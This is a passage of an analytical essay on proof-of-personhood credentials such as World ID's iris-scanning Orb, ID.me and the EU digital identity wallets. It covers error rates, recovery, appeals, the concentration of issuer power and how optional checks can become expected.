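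Another way for issuers to measure their errors is to recruit volunteers who have certainly never enrolled and count how many the system rejects. This would reveal larger failures, such as people whom the camera can't scan, but it would not establish very small error rates, since even a trial with no rejections among 10,000 people is consistent with a true rate of 3 in 10,000. The GSA study suggests that failures outside the matching software are the ones to look for. Issuers could also offer everyone a second scan. A chance match that only just met the threshold would often disappear, while a real duplicate would usually match again.

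Unmeasured errors matter less while little depends on the credential. A laid-off worker who fails ID.me's check may miss her rent, but a person an Orb rejects today mostly loses access to optional features in a few apps. These low stakes are a good reason to measure the errors now, before more depends on the credential.

### Second routes that can't check uniqueness

In unemployment insurance, the worst delays came at the second route, the video call with a trusted referee. The referee could at least settle the question by comparing a face with a document. If an eye disease prevents the Orb from reading a woman's irises, World's staff can confirm that she is human, but they can't tell by looking at her whether she is already among the 18 million people enrolled. The only obvious substitute is an identity document, which brings back the problem that iris scanning was meant to avoid. AI has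 also made video calls weaker evidence that there is a person at the other end, so a careful issuer would want the second route to be in person, which requires an office within reach.

Recovery is also a second route, for people who lose their phones. Adler and colleagues argue that nobody should lose access to vital services by misplacing a phone, and that issuers should test their fallback procedures on unusual cases. But they recognise that if it is too easy to cancel a credential and get another, people can collect several.

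According to WorldDAO's *World ID*, another chapter of the older white paper, someone without a backup can return to an Orb and have the credential reissued after another scan. But the new credential may come with new pseudonyms, so a ticket tout who has bought his one permitted ticket could recover his World ID and appear as a new customer. For votes, the chapter suggests counting only people who last recovered their credential before voting began. That works for a vote with a fixed date, but does little for a site that wants to ban someone permanently.

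The system can also fail many people at once. If criminals compromise an Orb, the foundation behind World can put every credential that Orb issued on a deny list, and honest holders then have to visit another Orb. California did something similar when it suspended 1.4 million claims and sent most of the claimants to ID.me. World's chapter allows a gentler option for outdated devices, with perhaps a year's notice before credentials expire. But an issuer that doesn't know its users' names may find it hard to warn them, and people who live far from an Orb will have the most trouble replacing their credentials.

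### What a "verified human" badge certifies

For years, customers believed GSA's false claim that Login.gov's identity checks met IAL2, and even a genuine IAL2 certificate doesn't include a pass rate. With a personhood credential, anyone can check mathematically that the credential is valid and that its holder has not already used it on the site, so a false claim like GSA's would be much harder to sustain about that part of the system.

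The mathematics can't show that the issuer's enrolment check was sound, or that the person who enrolled is the one using the credential now. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a user can open a verified account and hand it to an AI agent. They also expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts for others to use, if services don't limit how often a credential can be used. A "verified human" badge on a dating profile therefore shows only that some human once enrolled, though readers will probably take it to mean more.

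World planned to narrow this gap by asking users for a selfie, which their phone would compare with a picture taken by the Orb. WorldDAO advised reserving this for low-stakes uses, because nobody can be sure that a user's phone is running the right software or receiving a real camera image. A site that accepts the credential needs to know which check was done each time it is used, just as an agency needs to know which checks an IAL2 label represents.

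Europe's digital identity wallets were credited with progress before any were in use. A 2026 assessment circulated by the Council of the EU reviewed 42 recommendations on digital policy and found "significant progress" on only one, the wallet, because every member state was developing it and large pilots had taken place. Yet the EU's cybersecurity agency found that no wallet had been deployed or certified in early 2026 and expected no security standard for them by the end of the year, as quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. The assessment measured governments' activity, so it does not show whether the wallets will work for citizens.

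### Appeals against an issuer

If a state denies someone benefits, she can demand a written decision and a hearing, at least once she has managed to file a claim, but a private company that refuses to issue her a credential owes her neither. Pseudonymity would also make it harder for her to dispute a false match, because she would need evidence about the person she was matched with, and the system is designed not to record who that is.

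Websites that use the credential can also make mistakes, and these may be harder to escape. If a forum bans someone unfairly now, she can open another account, but with one credential per person, a ban can last as long as the credential does. Adler and colleagues note that this could harm people who break a rule by accident, and they call for sites to make their rules easy to find. That would help people avoid bans, but it wouldn't give them a way to contest one.

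Data protection regulators have come closest to providing a forum. Governments have restricted World's data collection in several countries, and some later lifted the restrictions. In March 2024 Spain's regulator ordered the company to stop collecting data there for up to three months, after complaints that it had scanned minors and that people could not withdraw their consent. Bavaria's regulator, the EU's lead regulator for World, ordered it in December 2024 to give users a proper way to have their data deleted, and World appealed. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator barred it from paying people for iris scans, and in May a Kenyan court ordered it to delete biometric data it had collected in Kenya.

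These decisions were about consent and data, and none of them gives a person whom the Orb wrongly rejected a right to have the rejection reviewed. The Bavarian order also exposes a conflict that any issuer using biometrics to check uniqueness will face. If a person has all their iris data deleted, the system can't recognise them when they try to enrol again, but if it keeps enough to recognise them, it hasn't deleted everything they asked it to.

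An appeal is easier to imagine when a government issues the credential. If a state refuses a citizen a wallet, she can challenge the decision through whatever procedures her country provides. This is an advantage of document-based designs, but it leaves out people without documents. About 850 million people worldwide have no official identification, and refugees may struggle to keep theirs.

### One issuer or several

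ID.me became hard to replace because agencies depended on its accounts. An iris database creates a stronger dependence, because the uniqueness check works only if everyone is in the same database. If World had a rival with its own scanners and database, a person could enrol with both. According to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, Tools for Humanity ran the check when that text was written, although WorldDAO lists as a goal that no single organisation should control who gets a credential. Researchers have since developed a method for World that splits the comparison among three parties so that none can read a person's iris code alone. This protects the data, but new users must still be checked against a single database.

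Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. Someone whom one issuer rejects can go to another, and no single issuer can shut a person out of the internet. But people can then hold more than one credential, so if a forum accepts five issuers, one person can open five accounts. This is still a great improvement for a forum that was fighting off thousands of accounts, since a spammer who wants 10,000 would need the credentials of at least 2,000 people.

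Letting each person hold several credentials is not good enough where each person must count exactly once. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a sceptical essay, notes that the project's founders hoped it would support global democratic processes and perhaps a universal basic income funded by AI. Neither would work if one person could have five votes or five incomes. The most ambitious uses therefore need a single issuer, or several that share records closely enough to act as one, and these uses would also give the issuer the most power over people.

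Europe's wallets will split the power among 27 governments, but a resident of Latvia will still depend mainly on Latvia. She has other options as long as services keep accepting them. Estonia's information authority, RIA, emphasises in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that the wallet is voluntary and that people can still use an ID card or Mobile ID, the country's phone-based login.

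Changing providers after a breach wouldn't undo a leak of iris data, because people can't change their irises. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that a compromise of even processed iris data would be permanent. The Nexus breach exposed pictures of driving licences, which states can at least reissue.

### From optional to expected

Identity checks often spread beyond their original purpose. ID.me moved from military discounts to unemployment benefits and taxes, and India's Aadhaar was later used to determine who could collect subsidised food in Jharkhand. World, which began with a cryptocurrency, is also expanding. Tinder now gives users verified by World ID five free "boosts" that make their profiles more visible (signumgc, *Prevent Double Human*). DocuSign and Zoom have announced links with World. World also offers a kit to help musicians keep bots from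 buying up concert tickets, and in September 2026 it released tools for age and identity checks (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). A month later it moved into banking (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

Each of these uses is optional for now, but that can change. Adler and colleagues describe how for AI agents, and the same mechanism applies to people. Once most honest users show a credential, not showing one becomes suspicious. Suppose a site has 1,000 accounts, 100 of them fake, and 90 per cent of the genuine users verify. That leaves 190 unverified accounts, of which 90 are genuine and 100 are fake. An unverified account used to have a one in ten chance of being fake, and now the chance is more than half. The site then has a sensible reason to block unverified accounts, even if nobody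 has made the credential compulsory. If it does, 90 genuine people lose access. They may lack an Orb nearby or an accepted document, or may distrust the company.

Zero-knowledge proofs limit what a site learns when someone shows a credential, but they don't limit how many sites ask for one. They may even encourage more requests by making each one less intrusive. Even with these proofs, sites can still track people through their browsers. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports warnings from digital rights groups that the safeguards on Europe's wallets are not ready and that the system could make people easier to track.

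Legal limits on who may demand a credential go further. India's Supreme Court ruled that banks could not require Aadhaar details to open an account. Adler and colleagues suggest that sites use personhood credentials for extra features and leave the basic service open to everyone. They leave open whether the law should stop services from requiring a government-issued personhood credential where they currently may not require government ID. The EU's wallet is voluntary, and European Commission rules require organisations that accept it to provide information to national registers. These registers make abuse easier to find by letting officials see who asks for the data. They won't protect a person whose bank accepts other identification but makes using it slow and inconvenient. According to Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development, the European Commission expects the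 wallet's uses to include disability cards, driving licences and age checks. For some of these, a slow alternative could cause people considerable difficulty.

Public benefits are a possible later use of personhood credentials. Adler and colleagues suggest that aid organisations could screen applicants with them to stop floods of automated claims, while warning that extra paperwork already keeps many eligible people from getting help. The credential would limit how many claims one thief could file under stolen names, and such repeat filing caused most of the damage from identity theft in 2020. But an unemployment office would still have to find out who the claimant is, whether she lost her job and what she used to earn. Unless the office dropped an existing check, a laid-off worker could be wrongly turned away at one more step.
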